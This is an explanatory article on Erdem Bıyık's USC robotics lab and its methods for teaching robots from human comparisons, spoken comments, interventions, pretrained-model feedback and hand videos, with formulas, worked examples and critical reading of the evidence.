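# Erdem Bıyık's research at USC on robots that learn from human feedback

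## The lab, its mission and the preference learning it started from

The Learning and Interactive Robot Autonomy Lab (Lira Lab) at the University of Southern California (USC) develops methods that let people who are not robotics experts teach robots new tasks and adjust how the robots carry them out. Erdem Bıyık, an assistant professor of computer science, has led the lab since August 2023. He completed an undergraduate degree in electrical engineering at Bilkent University in Ankara and a PhD at Stanford, where he worked with the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh from 2017 to 2022. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher with Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

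According to its website, LiraLab aims to equip robots, and AI agents more generally, to learn from, adapt to and influence the people and other agents around them. The lab first uses machine learning to model people's behavior and goals from information that they "leak or explicitly provide". For example, people explicitly provide information when they pick the better of two robot motions, and leak it when they glance at a cup before reaching for it. The robot then uses the model to adapt during the interaction, provided the adaptation is "beneficial and sustainable".

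At the end of November 2026, LiraLab's *People* page listed one postdoctoral researcher, Ruiqi Wang (robots that learn efficiently from humans), and six PhD students: Yigit Korkmaz (learning from many forms of human feedback), Yutai Zhou (preference feedback), Pavel Czempin (safe behavior in situations unlike the training data), Ayano Hiranaka (agents that adapt along with their users), Bo-Ruei Huang (dexterous manipulation) and Yimin Tang (path finding for many robots at once). Four students had finished co-advised PhDs: Sumedh Sontakke (foundation models for robots), now at Amazon; Ayush Jain (decisions in complex action spaces), now at Meta; Jesse Zhang (adapting robots with large models), now at the University of Washington; and Anthony Liang (learning from natural human guidance), now at Toyota Research Institute. The Airbus Institute for Engineering Research has funded part of the work,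 and an Amazon Research Award followed in September 2026 for a project on human-robot communication. The largest sum on record is a 2026 young investigator award from the US Office of Naval Research. It provides $750,000 over three years for many-fingered robot hands that learn from human feedback in real time (Tang 2026, *Multi-fingered Robots Could Transform Shipboard Operations and Autonomous Maintenance*). Bıyık was one of 23 professors sharing about $17 million that year, according to Duffie's report for the Navy, *2026 Young Investigators* (2026). LiraLab's *Publications* page also lists work outside human feedback, such as multi-agent path finding, adaptive brain stimulation and navigation for legged robots.

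### The problem with demonstrations

A robot's policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, that picks its actions from what it observes. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the robot. Engineers train policies in two main ways. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy actions that somebody has demonstrated. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error, and somebody has to supply a reward function, which scores how good the robot's behavior is for a task or a user.

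Large pretrained models have reduced this burden without removing it. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text, and roboticists have extended such models to output robot actions as well. Octo, one generalist policy, learned from hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. But as Bıyık (2025) points out in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, engineers still fine-tune a generalist on hundreds more demonstrations of a particular job to make it reliable at that job. They usually record these by teleoperation, controlling the robot remotely. A laboratory can pay for this, but a person who wants a kitchen robot to stack plates differently lacks the equipment and the skill, and probably the patience.

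In the position paper *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025), Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, including Bıyık, observe that end users still cannot teach a robot the way they would train a pet, a child or a junior colleague. They worry that the pursuit of a general-purpose robot built from massive datasets is pushing aside research on interactive teaching.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

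Bıyık's work at Stanford started from the observation that people can often judge a motion they could not produce. In a preference comparison, the robot shows a person two trajectories and the person says which is better, without having to control the robot with a joystick.

To learn from the answers, the robot needs a guess about what lies behind them. In the early work the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer picks in advance, such as speed or distance from obstacles. The features are known and the weights, w, are personal: one user cares mostly about speed, another about keeping clear of the glassware. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and revises it by Bayes' rule after every answer:

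P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

Weights that made the actual answers likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The missing piece is the probability of an answer given the weights. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Here R(A) is the reward of trajectory A. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B has a reward of 0.2, the formula gives 2.72 / 3.72, or a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and 98% when A's reward is higher by 4. Under this model, people sometimes mistakenly prefer the trajectory with the lower reward, mostly when the two rewards are close.

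As a simplified example, suppose the robot considers only two kinds of user, which it starts out treating as equally likely. A careful user scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, and a hurried user scores them the other way round. If the person picks A, the probability that they are careful rises from 50% to 73%. A second answer of the same kind raises it to 88%. No single answer rules out either kind of user, so later answers can correct for a mistaken one.

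### Choosing the question

Many pairs of trajectories teach the robot almost nothing, so it matters which pair it shows the user. An earlier method, volume removal, chose the question that would eliminate as many candidate weights as possible. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that comparing two identical trajectories is a global optimum of this method, even though the answer teaches the robot nothing. The volume-removal score is highest when the robot considers each answer equally likely, as it does when the trajectories are identical. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimization tended to get stuck on other, more informative questions. Even then, it favored questions that were hard to answer. To learn a user's preferred speed between 0 and 10 meters per second, for example, it would ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

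Their replacement picks the question with the highest mutual information between the answer and the weights, also called information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, which comes from the person's own inconsistency. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person finds obvious. In the toy case above, the robot is completely unsure of the answer (1 bit), but the user answers with only 73% consistency, which accounts for 0.84 bits of that uncertainty, so the question provides only 0.16 bits of information. It would provide 0.87 bits if the trajectories differed by 4 in reward instead of 1, and none if they were identical.

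The formula also gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. The robot subtracts a penalty, such as one for the user's time, from each question's information gain. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it should stop exactly when the best remaining question has a negative net value. They also let users answer "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers in simulation.

In four simulated environments, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions, information gain learned faster than volume removal every time. Then came people: 15 participants worked with a driving and a tossing simulation, and 12 with a real Fetch robot arm. Each answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order and without knowing which was which. In all three settings they rated the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulations they also preferred the motion that the robot had optimized from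 those answers. (The researchers skipped this last test on the Fetch, where computing the optimal motion was too expensive.)

Bıyık later said that information gain needed ten times less data than its main rival, volume removal, and other baselines of the time. That figure should be read in the context of the 2019 work. The rewards had a handful of hand-picked features, volume removal had a provable defect, and the simulated users answered according to the same kind of choice model that the robot assumed. The human study gives stronger evidence that there is a saving than that it is tenfold. In follow-up work, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) combined comparisons with demonstrations in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* and again found that information gain outperformed volume removal, both in simulations and with real users. The group packaged these methods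 for other researchers in a Python library, which Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) describe in *APReL*.

### At most one bit

The answer to "A or B?" carries at most one bit of information, however well the question is chosen, because the information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the answer. An answer with two possible values has an entropy of at most one bit. Twenty perfect questions with perfect answers could single out one candidate among about a million, which is plenty for learning a few weights but very little for a modern reward model, a neural network with thousands of parameters or more that estimates the reward function. A teleoperated demonstration, by comparison, contains an action for every moment of the task. Active learning can only bring each question closer to the one-bit limit, and most of the lab's later work looks for feedback that carries more information.

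The lab still works on learning from comparisons. Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, apply information-gain querying to neural-network rewards. To calculate the information gain, the robot must draw many plausible reward models from its current belief. This is easy when the reward has only a few weights, but computationally hard for a neural network, because a standard (Gaussian) belief needs a table of how every parameter varies with every other. The middle layer of their small networks alone has 4,096 weights, which would require a table of more than 16 million entries.

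Their method, PreferenceEKF, relies on evidence that good solutions for a neural network lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than the network has parameters. It first trains the network on eight labeled comparisons with ordinary gradient descent, saving 200 snapshots of the parameters during training. It then extracts 200 main directions of change from the snapshots and describes any reward network by how far to move along each one. This takes only 200 numbers, so the table shrinks to 40,000 entries.

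An extended Kalman filter updates the belief after each answer. Roboticists use this algorithm to estimate hidden quantities from noisy measurements; here, the hidden quantities are the 200 numbers and the measurement is the person's answer. The filter approximates the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line at the current best estimate and corrects that estimate in proportion to the prediction error. If the model gave A a 73% chance, the error is 0.27 when the person picks A and 0.73 in the other direction when they pick B. The filter doesn't need to revisit old answers. To choose the next question, the method draws 100 reward networks from the belief and compares the information gain of the available pairs.

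Zhou and Bıyık tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, with up to 60 questions for each. Over the course of learning, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers better than three of the four other methods and about as well as the fourth, a sampling method. PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, while the sampling method took 780. Part of this difference comes from the set-up, because the other methods retrained on all past answers after each new one. When the researchers limited the other methods to the same amount of computation as PreferenceEKF, those that depend on gradient descent failed to learn.

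The filter works, but the evidence that choosing the questions helps is much weaker. PreferenceEKF with information-gain questions was only on par with PreferenceEKF with random questions (p = 0.077), even though this line of research is built on choosing the right questions. An ensemble of separately trained networks, the common alternative, clearly gained from chosen questions but still ended up behind PreferenceEKF. The better predictions also made no visible difference to the robots' behavior. Policies trained on the rewards from all the methods performed about equally well, on par with or slightly below policies trained on the true reward.

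A computer gave most of the answers in these experiments by comparing the true rewards of the two trajectories, with some errors added deliberately. When Zhou and Bıyık used crowd-sourced answers from real people instead, no method predicted the answers well, and choosing which questions to ask didn't help. They attribute this to the crowd having several different preferences, while a Gaussian belief has a single peak and can represent only one. They designed the method for a single annotator, which suits a household robot with one owner reasonably well, but they have not yet shown that it works with such an owner answering the questions.

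### The wider list of problems

Bıyık had already helped catalog difficulties of this kind in a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model on people's judgments and then optimizes a policy against it. He and 31 other researchers published the survey in July 2023, just before he moved to USC. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about language models, but much of its analysis also applies to robots. It separates problems that better engineering could solve from fundamental ones, which no version of the technique can fully remove. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later made the survey a finalist for its outstanding papers of 2024, according to LiraLab's *News* page.

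The lab took up several of the fundamental problems, including the tradeoff between how much information feedback contains and how easily people can give it. A comparison is easy to give but omits how strongly the person feels, which can mislead. Casper and colleagues imagine an option that evaluators always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, when they overlook its merits. The second is worth 4 on average, yet it loses most comparisons. Corrections contain more information but take effort and skill. Language contains still more but is hard to turn into a reward. The lab has worked on both, with comparative language feedback in 2024 and MILE, a method for learning from interventions, in 2025.

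The survey also warns that reward models can rely on incidental features of the training data, even when every label is correct, and then fail in new situations. It argues that a single reward function cannot represent people who disagree. In the language-model studies it cites, pairs of annotators, or annotators and researchers, agreed only 63% to 77% of the time. The usual methods treat this disagreement as noise, so the learned reward follows the majority. The lab worked on both problems in its reward-model research of 2025 and 2026, the period that also produced Robometer, a reward model meant to work across many robots and tasks.

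## 2023 to 2024: feedback in words and feedback from pretrained models

To answer "A or B?", a user has to watch two robot motions, and the one-bit answer leaves out the reason for the choice. *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants the robot to move quickly and keep away from fragile objects. If one trajectory is quick but passes close to the objects, and the other keeps its distance but is slow, the user has to weigh speed against distance.

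In 2023 and 2024, Bıyık and his collaborators tried two ways to reduce the time people spend answering questions. One lets the user say what should change, so each answer contains more information. The other asks a pretrained model the questions instead, and it can answer thousands without taking up anyone's time.

### A shared space for motions and comments

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), the user watches a single trajectory and says how it should be different, for example "move farther from the stove". To connect this sentence with the robot's motion, Yang and colleagues represent both as embeddings, which are vectors inside a neural network. One network turns each state and action of the trajectory into a vector, then averages these vectors into one, φ. A pretrained language model, T5, turns the sentence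 into a vector ψ with the same number of dimensions, so the robot can add the two or measure whether they point the same way.

Each training example contains two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence that describes how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't express a preference. "Move faster" is a correct label whenever B is faster than A, even if the eventual user wants a slow robot. A manufacturer could therefore collect these examples once and use them for every customer.

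Training reduces the following loss:

alignment loss = −log sigmoid(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

Here φ_B − φ_A is the step from A to B in the embedding space. Its dot product with ψ is large when the sentence vector points in the direction of the step. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns the dot product into a probability, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model, where x is the difference between two rewards. Suppose B is 0.5 farther from the stove than A, and "farther" is a vector of length 1 along the distance axis. Then the dot product is 0.5, the probability is 62% and the loss is 0.47. If "farther" pointed the opposite way, the probability would be 38% and the loss 0.97, and training would turn the vector around. A second term keeps the sentence vectors close to length 1 and prevents the trajectory vectors from growing much longer than 1.

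After training, the robot can treat a comment as a direction in the embedding space. If the user watches a trajectory with embedding φ and makes a comment with embedding ψ, a better trajectory should lie near φ + ψ.

### What the choice of comment reveals

Yang and colleagues use this imagined trajectory to learn the user's reward function. The reward model scores embeddings, so it needs only the point φ + ψ. The robot never has to carry out the trajectory, and there may be no real motion with exactly that embedding.

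The comment first of all tells the robot that the user prefers the imagined trajectory to the one they saw. This is the explicit preference, and the Bradley-Terry model gives its probability. But the user could have commented on anything, including the speed or the height of the arm. As Bıyık, in *Learning from Human Feedback*, his lecture slides on the subject, puts it, the user "intentionally chose" what to say. If they mentioned the stove, then moving away from the stove would probably improve the motion more than any other change. The method turns this into implicit preferences. It draws several other sentences from a prepared list, works out the imagined trajectory that each would have led to, and trains the reward model to rank the user's choice above them:

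explicit loss = −log P(φ + ψ preferred to φ)

implicit loss = −average over other comments ψ′ of log P(φ + ψ preferred to φ + ψ′)

A toy embedding space has two axes, speed and distance from the stove. The robot shows the user a trajectory at (0.2, 0.1). "Faster" is (1, 0) and "farther" is (0, 1). The user's reward weights are 0.1 for speed and 0.9 for distance, and the user says "farther".

| Trajectory | Embedding | Reward |
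|---|---|---|
| Shown to the user | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.11 |
| Imagined after "farther" | (0.2, 1.1) | 1.01 |
| Imagined after "faster" | (1.2, 0.1) | 0.21 |

The explicit preference compares 1.01 with 0.11, and the difference of 0.90 gives a probability of 0.71. The implicit preference compares 1.01 with 0.21, and the difference of 0.80 gives a probability of 0.69.

A second user might care about speed as much as distance, with weights of 0.9 for both. The explicit probability is still 0.71, because "farther" changes only the distance. The implicit probability falls to 0.50, because "faster" would have helped this user just as much. Only the implicit preference distinguishes the two users, and it requires no extra effort from them.

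This is also how a comment can exceed the one-bit limit. In one simulation, comments covered five features of the motion, each in two directions, so picking one of the ten possible comments can provide up to 3.3 bits.

The implicit preference relies on people mentioning the change that would help most. If someone instead mentioned the last thing they noticed, or whatever is easiest to put into words, the robot would learn the wrong priorities. Yang and colleagues found that the two losses together worked better than either alone, but they tested this only with simulated users. Those users were programmed to comment mostly on the feature with the largest weighted shortfall, so they largely fit the assumption behind the implicit loss.

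### Results in simulation

Yang and colleagues simulated two robot arms, one that had to lift a cube near a bottle in Robosuite and one that had to push a button in Meta-World. They wrote short lists of comments and had GPT-3.5 rephrase them, which produced 629 sentences for the first task and 660 for the second. They tested the embeddings on trajectories and sentences held back from training. The sentence's embedding pointed in the same general direction as the step between the two trajectories' embeddings in 84.9% of cases in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they left T5 unchanged and trained only the trajectory network, accuracy dropped to 76% and 73%.

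The early preference work at Stanford depended on hand-picked features. The network here doesn't need them as inputs, but the researchers still used a list of them (height, speed, distances and success at the task) to generate the sentences and match them to pairs of trajectories. The robot learned directions for the features on that list.

The simplest way to use the embeddings is to improve one trajectory step by step. The robot shows a trajectory, receives a comment, and searches a fixed set for the trajectory whose difference from the current one best matches the comment. In 100 runs of 15 rounds each with simulated users, the trajectories improved in both environments but stopped improving before they reached the best available. Because each step ignores earlier comments, the robot may move away from the stove after one comment, then speed up and drift back after the next, cycling among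 fairly good motions.

Learning a reward avoids this because the reward model trains on the whole history of comments. In tests with three simulated users per environment, the reward model predicted their preferences accurately after fewer questions than a model trained on comparisons. It also found the best trajectory sooner, and this advantage was clearest in Meta-World.

### Ten people and a kitchen robot

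Yang and colleagues then recruited ten people to teach a real WidowX arm in front of a kitchen set. The arm had to take a spoon from a hook on the wall without passing over a pan on the stove. The researchers had trained the embeddings on some of 321 recorded trajectories, and recorded another 32 to show the participants.

In the first part, the participants improved one trajectory with up to ten comments. They gave the experience good ratings. Some were satisfied quickly, but others needed many rounds. The researchers suspect that the 32 trajectories didn't include the motion some people wanted.

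The second part compared the two kinds of feedback. Each participant answered 20 questions with comments and 20 with comparisons, and half started with each method. After every five questions, they rated the motion the robot currently ranked best. Comments scored 23.9% higher on average in a survey afterwards, which covered topics such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much participants trusted it. Participants also rated the motions learned from comments significantly higher over the whole session (p < 0.05). Each comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including typing.

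Nine of the ten participants found comments time-efficient, but only one said this of comparisons. Eight found comments adaptable, versus three for comparisons. More participants found comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for comments), probably because pressing a button takes less thought than writing a sentence.

The study supports the claim that comments teach a robot more per question than comparisons. It is weaker evidence that everyday users could personalize a robot this way. Participants were told to aim for a successful pickup that avoided the pan, which left mainly the speed to personal taste. They were also given sample comments such as "avoid the pan better". Nor were they typical of the public. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a journal extension of the work, reports that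 the ten participants had an average age of 24 and rated their own experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5. Seven had interacted with a robot before.

The robot also understands only comments about objects that appeared in its training data. Hirota and colleagues add that people often speak less precisely than the method requires. For example, "Be careful around that stove" doesn't specify which feature should change, or in which direction.

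### Is it twice as fast?

In his 2025 overview, Bıyık says learning from comments is "almost 2×" faster in wall-clock time than learning from comparisons, because the user watches one trajectory instead of two. He cites only the 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues for this, who measured a time saving of 11.3% per question, a speedup of about 1.13×. The journal extension repeats the 11.3% and adds no new timing against comparisons, so neither study supports a factor of almost two.

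The figure may come from the number of trajectories the user watches, which does fall by half. In the experiment, thinking and typing took up most of the time this saved. Speaking instead of typing would probably recover some of it, as Hirota and colleagues point out. Comments could also save more time overall than they do per question, if users need fewer of them to reach an equally good result. The higher ratings suggest this, but neither paper reports how long people took to reach a given rating.

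### Choosing which motion to show

Yang and colleagues picked the trajectories at random. The journal extension's main addition is a way to choose them, adapted from the information-gain rule that Bıyık developed for comparisons in 2019. The robot now looks for a single trajectory that the user would know how to comment on, but for which the robot cannot predict the comment.

To do this, it has to estimate what users with different reward weights would say. Hirota and colleagues assume that a comment is more likely the more closely its direction matches the direction from the displayed trajectory to the user's ideal one. Finding every hypothetical user's ideal trajectory would take a lot of computation, so they use the user's weights as the ideal embedding instead. This works if the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries and the weights and embeddings all have a length of about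 1, because the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is largest when they are identical. In the toy example, the step from the trajectory at (0.2, 0.1) to the weights at (0.1, 0.9) is (−0.1, 0.8), so the robot would rate "farther" as a much more likely comment from this user than "faster".

Because the number of possible comments is unlimited, the robot estimates the information gain from a sample of weights and a sample of comments.

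In simulation, the reward model learned faster from chosen trajectories than from random ones, and random ones with comments were already faster than comparisons. The advantage of choosing trajectories was much less clear with people. Another ten participants gave the chosen trajectories an 8.31% higher survey score on average, but their ratings of the learned motions were not significantly better (p < 0.33). Hirota and colleagues attribute this to the small set of trajectories. Each participant saw 20 of 32, so a random selection overlapped heavily with a careful one. That is plausible, but the benefit of careful selection remains unproven for real users, much as in the later PreferenceEKF experiments.

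### Asking a pretrained model instead

Even a well-chosen comment takes a person's time, and reinforcement learning can require thousands of judgments. The second approach gets these judgments from a model pretrained on large collections of images, video and text. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, Bıyık presents large pretrained models as an alternative to active learning for collecting comparisons with less effort.

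*RoboCLIP* (2023), by Sumedh Sontakke, Jesse Zhang and colleagues, including Bıyık, computes a robot's reward from one video of the task or a sentence describing it, so nobody has to write a reward function or answer questions. A pretrained video-and-language model turns the video or sentence into an embedding, then does the same with a video of the robot's attempt. The reward is the similarity between the two embeddings. A robot that has to close a drawer, for example, gets a higher reward when the video of its attempt resembles the demonstration or fits the words "closing a drawer". The robot uses this reward to learn the task through reinforcement learning.

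Sontakke and colleagues tested this on simulated manipulation tasks. They reported two to three times the performance of competing imitation learning methods, using only a single demonstration or description. The drawback is that the robot gets only one score per attempt. If it reaches for the right cup and then drops it, the score doesn't show which part went wrong.

Other researchers had already used similarity scores, for example to reward a Minecraft player for images that match "collect wood". According to *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), such scores are often noisy and inconsistent, and depend heavily on how the user words the task and how closely the robot's camera images resemble the model's training images. Rephrasing the instruction could therefore change a robot's reward for the same motion.

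*RL-VLM-F* (2024), by Yufei Wang, Zhanyi Sun and colleagues, again including Bıyık, has a vision-language model make comparisons instead. An example about people in Bıyık's lecture slides illustrates why this might help. People find it hard to answer "How dark is this blue?" reliably, but they can easily answer "Which blue is darker?"

The method starts with a written goal and an untrained policy. As the robot acts, the program stores camera images and regularly picks pairs of them. It sends the vision-language model two prompts about each pair. In response to the first, the model describes both images in free-form text and compares how well each achieves the goal. The second prompt contains that description, and the model responds by labeling the better image. A reward model trains on these labels as it would on a person's answers. The policy then trains on the learned reward and produces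 new images, and the cycle repeats. Only the goal changes in the prompts from task to task.

Wang and colleagues tested this approach on simulated tasks that ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to opening a drawer and folding a cloth, and it outperformed earlier methods that derived rewards from pretrained models. *RL-VLM-F* relied on the versions of Gemini and GPT-4 Vision available around the start of 2024, and vision-language models have improved a great deal since. The comparison with older reward methods also gives little indication of how the approach would do against newer ones.

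Some limitations would remain even with better models. A single image can show whether the cloth is folded but not how fast the arm was moving. The model can pick the image closer to a stated goal, but it cannot account for a particular user's wish that the robot stay farther from the stove unless somebody includes that in the goal. Pretrained models can therefore do much of the work of teaching a robot what counts as success, but users still have to supply their personal preferences.

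Bıyık later said that both methods were also limited because their pretrained models had learned mainly from videos of humans, not robots. A model that has seen human hands open drawers may not recognize the same action by a metal gripper, often filmed from an unusual angle, and the robot then receives a low reward for a good attempt. This problem probably affects *RoboCLIP* more, because it scores a video of the whole motion. The other method uses images, and an open drawer looks much the same whoever opened it. In 2025 the lab responded with ReWiND, a reward model trained on videos of robots.

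## 2025: learning from interventions, demonstrations and gaze

In his 2025 overview for *AI Magazine*, Bıyık divides the training of a household robot into three stages. The manufacturer pretrains a generalist policy on large datasets. The user then adapts it to particular jobs with comparisons, comments or demonstrations. After that, the robot keeps learning from corrections people make while it works.

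### Questions and takeovers

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) had a robot stop during a task and ask which of two possible next actions was better. The robot estimates how much an answer would improve its performance, and uses this estimate to choose what to ask and when. The method outperformed the alternatives with fewer questions in a grid world, a driving simulation and a pushing task with a real robot. But while people can easily compare "turn left" with "turn right", they struggle to picture two slightly different movements of a robot arm, and each answer still provides at most one bit of information.

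The alternative is to let people take over whenever they want and show the robot what to do. Most earlier methods treat these interventions as extra demonstrations or as penalties. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that this ignores much of what the person communicates. If someone watches a robot load plates into the dishwasher and takes control only when it reaches for the wine glasses, they were presumably content with how it handled the plates.

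### When a person steps in

MILE (model-based intervention learning) uses this formula for the probability that a person intervenes:

P(intervene) = Φ(Q_human − expected Q_robot − c)

Q is the total future reward that follows from an action in the current situation. Q_human is its value for the action the person would take, and expected Q_robot is its average value for the actions they expect from the robot. People have to rely on these expectations, which are their mental model of the robot, because they decide before seeing its next action. The constant c represents the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when the result is zero.

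Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a counter, and c is 1. If the jar is glass, the person's own action might be worth 1.5 more than the one they expect from the robot, and the formula gives Φ(0.5), or a 69% chance that they intervene. If the jar is plastic, a fall matters less and the advantage might be only 0.6, which gives Φ(−0.4), or 34%. Letting the robot continue is therefore evidence that the jar is plastic. An observer who had considered glass and plastic equally likely would lower the probability of glass to 32%.

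The robot doesn't know the Q-values, so MILE replaces them with something it can learn. It assumes that people choose actions according to a Boltzmann distribution, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to many:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)) / sum of exp(Q) over all actions

Here π(a) is the probability that the person would choose action a. The sum is the same for every action, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

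Q(a) − Q(a′) = log π(a) − log π(a′)

An advantage of 1.5 thus means that the person is about 4.5 times as likely to choose their own action as the one they expect from the robot. For the plastic jar, the ratio is 1.8. MILE can now calculate the chance of an intervention from policies alone, without a reward function. Because the person's intended action isn't known in advance, MILE averages the formula over the actions they might choose.

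MILE trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which also stands in for π, since the goal is for the robot to act as the person would. The other represents the person's mental model. For continuous movements, the training loss has two equally weighted parts:

total loss = 0.5 × intervention loss + 0.5 × action loss

The intervention loss compares the predicted chance of an intervention with whether the person intervened at each moment, and it adjusts both networks. The action loss covers only the moments when the person was in control, and it trains the policy to make their actions more likely. If the networks predict a 69% chance of intervention and the person doesn't intervene, training lowers that prediction, partly by making the policy more likely to choose the action the person apparently expected and tolerated. After training, the robot needs only the policy.

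### How well MILE works

Korkmaz and Bıyık compared MILE with four main alternatives. HG-DAgger copies the person's actions during interventions. IWR and Sirius also copy the robot's own actions, and weight each action by rules of thumb. RLIF uses reinforcement learning and penalizes the robot for every intervention.

The simulated tasks were landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After one batch of at most 15 attempts, MILE had the best result on every task, tying with the three imitation methods on the lander and with RLIF on the peg. On the drawer and the peg, the researchers also retrained the policy after every attempt. Within ten rounds, MILE matched the expert that supplied the interventions, and it later surpassed that expert.

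These simulations favored MILE because the simulated people used its own formula to decide when to intervene. They also had realistic expectations of the robot, since their mental model of it was trained on 100 runs of its initial policy. The results show that MILE works when its assumptions hold.

In a test with a real person, a WidowX arm had to fit an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box. The person could take over with a game controller. After four rounds of three trajectories each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the three imitation methods made little progress. These 12 trajectories were in addition to 120 human demonstrations used to train the robot's initial policy, which still couldn't complete the task. MILE would save a user most of the work only if the manufacturer had already collected demonstrations of a very similar job.

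Ten participants, aged 20 to 28, then supervised the same task. They intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, so always predicting "no intervention" would be correct 60% to 70% of the time. MILE's predictions were better than that baseline and better than those of a neural network trained on interventions from earlier rounds. This is the most direct evidence for the formula, because the participants decided for themselves when to step in. But it covers a single task, and the participants had first watched three runs of the initial policy. MILE assumes that the supervisor has an accurate idea of what the robot is about to do, and a new owner's idea would be less accurate.

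The effort c is also less natural than the jar example suggests. The researchers tuned it for each task, from 3 for the lander to 150 for the button, and also adjusted the width of the normal distribution. A household robot would have to find suitable values by itself.

Another limitation, which Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge, is that the formula accounts only for the current situation. The networks receive the last few timesteps as input, but the formula doesn't model a person who notices a problem and waits to see whether the robot recovers.

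### Later evidence on timing

Two papers from Yale study this question with many more people. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analyzed 3,585 corrections from 120 participants, who each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to insert a block into a matching hole. Many participants waited until the robot had almost finished before correcting it.

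The researchers predicted the timing of corrections from seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it moved toward the goal. This worked better than using only the efficiency of its path, the usual basis for Boltzmann models of corrections. The result suggests that people react to more than inefficiency. The researchers also conclude that people's decisions depend on the robot's earlier motion as well as on the current situation, but the comparison doesn't establish this because both models received the whole motion as input.

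When a person first grabbed the arm, timing also helped to predict where they were about to move it, except when the analysis included the very latest corrections. Timing no longer helped once they let go, because they usually released the arm close to the goal.

In the second paper, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turned 876 of these corrections into preference comparisons. They assumed that people prefer the corrected motion to the one the robot had planned, and that people like the robot's behavior less and less in the moments before they intervene. A model trained on both kinds of comparison was significantly better than an adapted version of MILE at inferring the goal and forecasting interventions. For most models, forecasts were at or near their best when older moments in a ten-second window counted as much as recent ones, which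 is better evidence that history matters. The study doesn't show that the approach trains better robots than MILE, because the researchers converted MILE from policies to value functions and didn't train a robot with either method.

People can also explain why they intervened. In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), they add a short description to each correction, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the correction and the description into a rule that specifies when it applies and what the robot should avoid. The moments just before the takeover determine how bad things must get before the rule takes effect. The robot then generates several actions from its unchanged policy and picks the one that best satisfies the rule.

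In a simulated task with a coffee mug, this method reached 84% success after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger reached 28% with more corrections. A rule learned from one correction also prevented the same collision in all ten new scenes. These results suggest that stating the reason for a correction helps it carry over to new situations, though Bahety and colleagues didn't test MILE.

### Teaching with one video of a hand

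Interventions require a robot that can already attempt the task. People would normally teach a new task by demonstrating it with their own hands, but a video of a hand contains no robot actions to copy. Hong, Liang and colleagues (2025) solve this in *HAND Me the Data* by using the video to search the robot's existing data for similar motions.

The data come from "play", in which teleoperators move the robot and handle objects without a set task. HAND tracks one point on the person's hand in the video and one point on the gripper in the play recordings. It describes each path by the change in position between consecutive frames, so the starting point doesn't matter.

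Picking up a mug and picking up a cube can produce nearly identical paths, so HAND first keeps the robot clips whose opening and closing images look most like those in the person's video. It then searches these clips for the most similar paths, using an algorithm that can match a slow motion to a fast one. Finally, it takes a policy pretrained on all the play data and fine-tunes it on the matches, giving closer ones more weight. Fine-tuning changes only a small set of added parameters, which keeps training short.

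Hong and colleagues checked the 25 best matches for each of three tasks on a real WidowX arm. HAND found 15 clips of the robot reaching for the right block, 18 of it pressing a button and 11 of it closing a microwave. STRAP, which compares only images, found 5, 0 and 2. HAND's average success rate on the real robot was more than double that of the best alternative.

With HAND, a robot learned a long task, blending a carrot, in under four minutes, measured from the start of the demonstration to a working policy. The policy succeeded more than 70% of the time. But the person teaching the robot already knew the method, and the four minutes don't include the time spent collecting the play data and pretraining on it.

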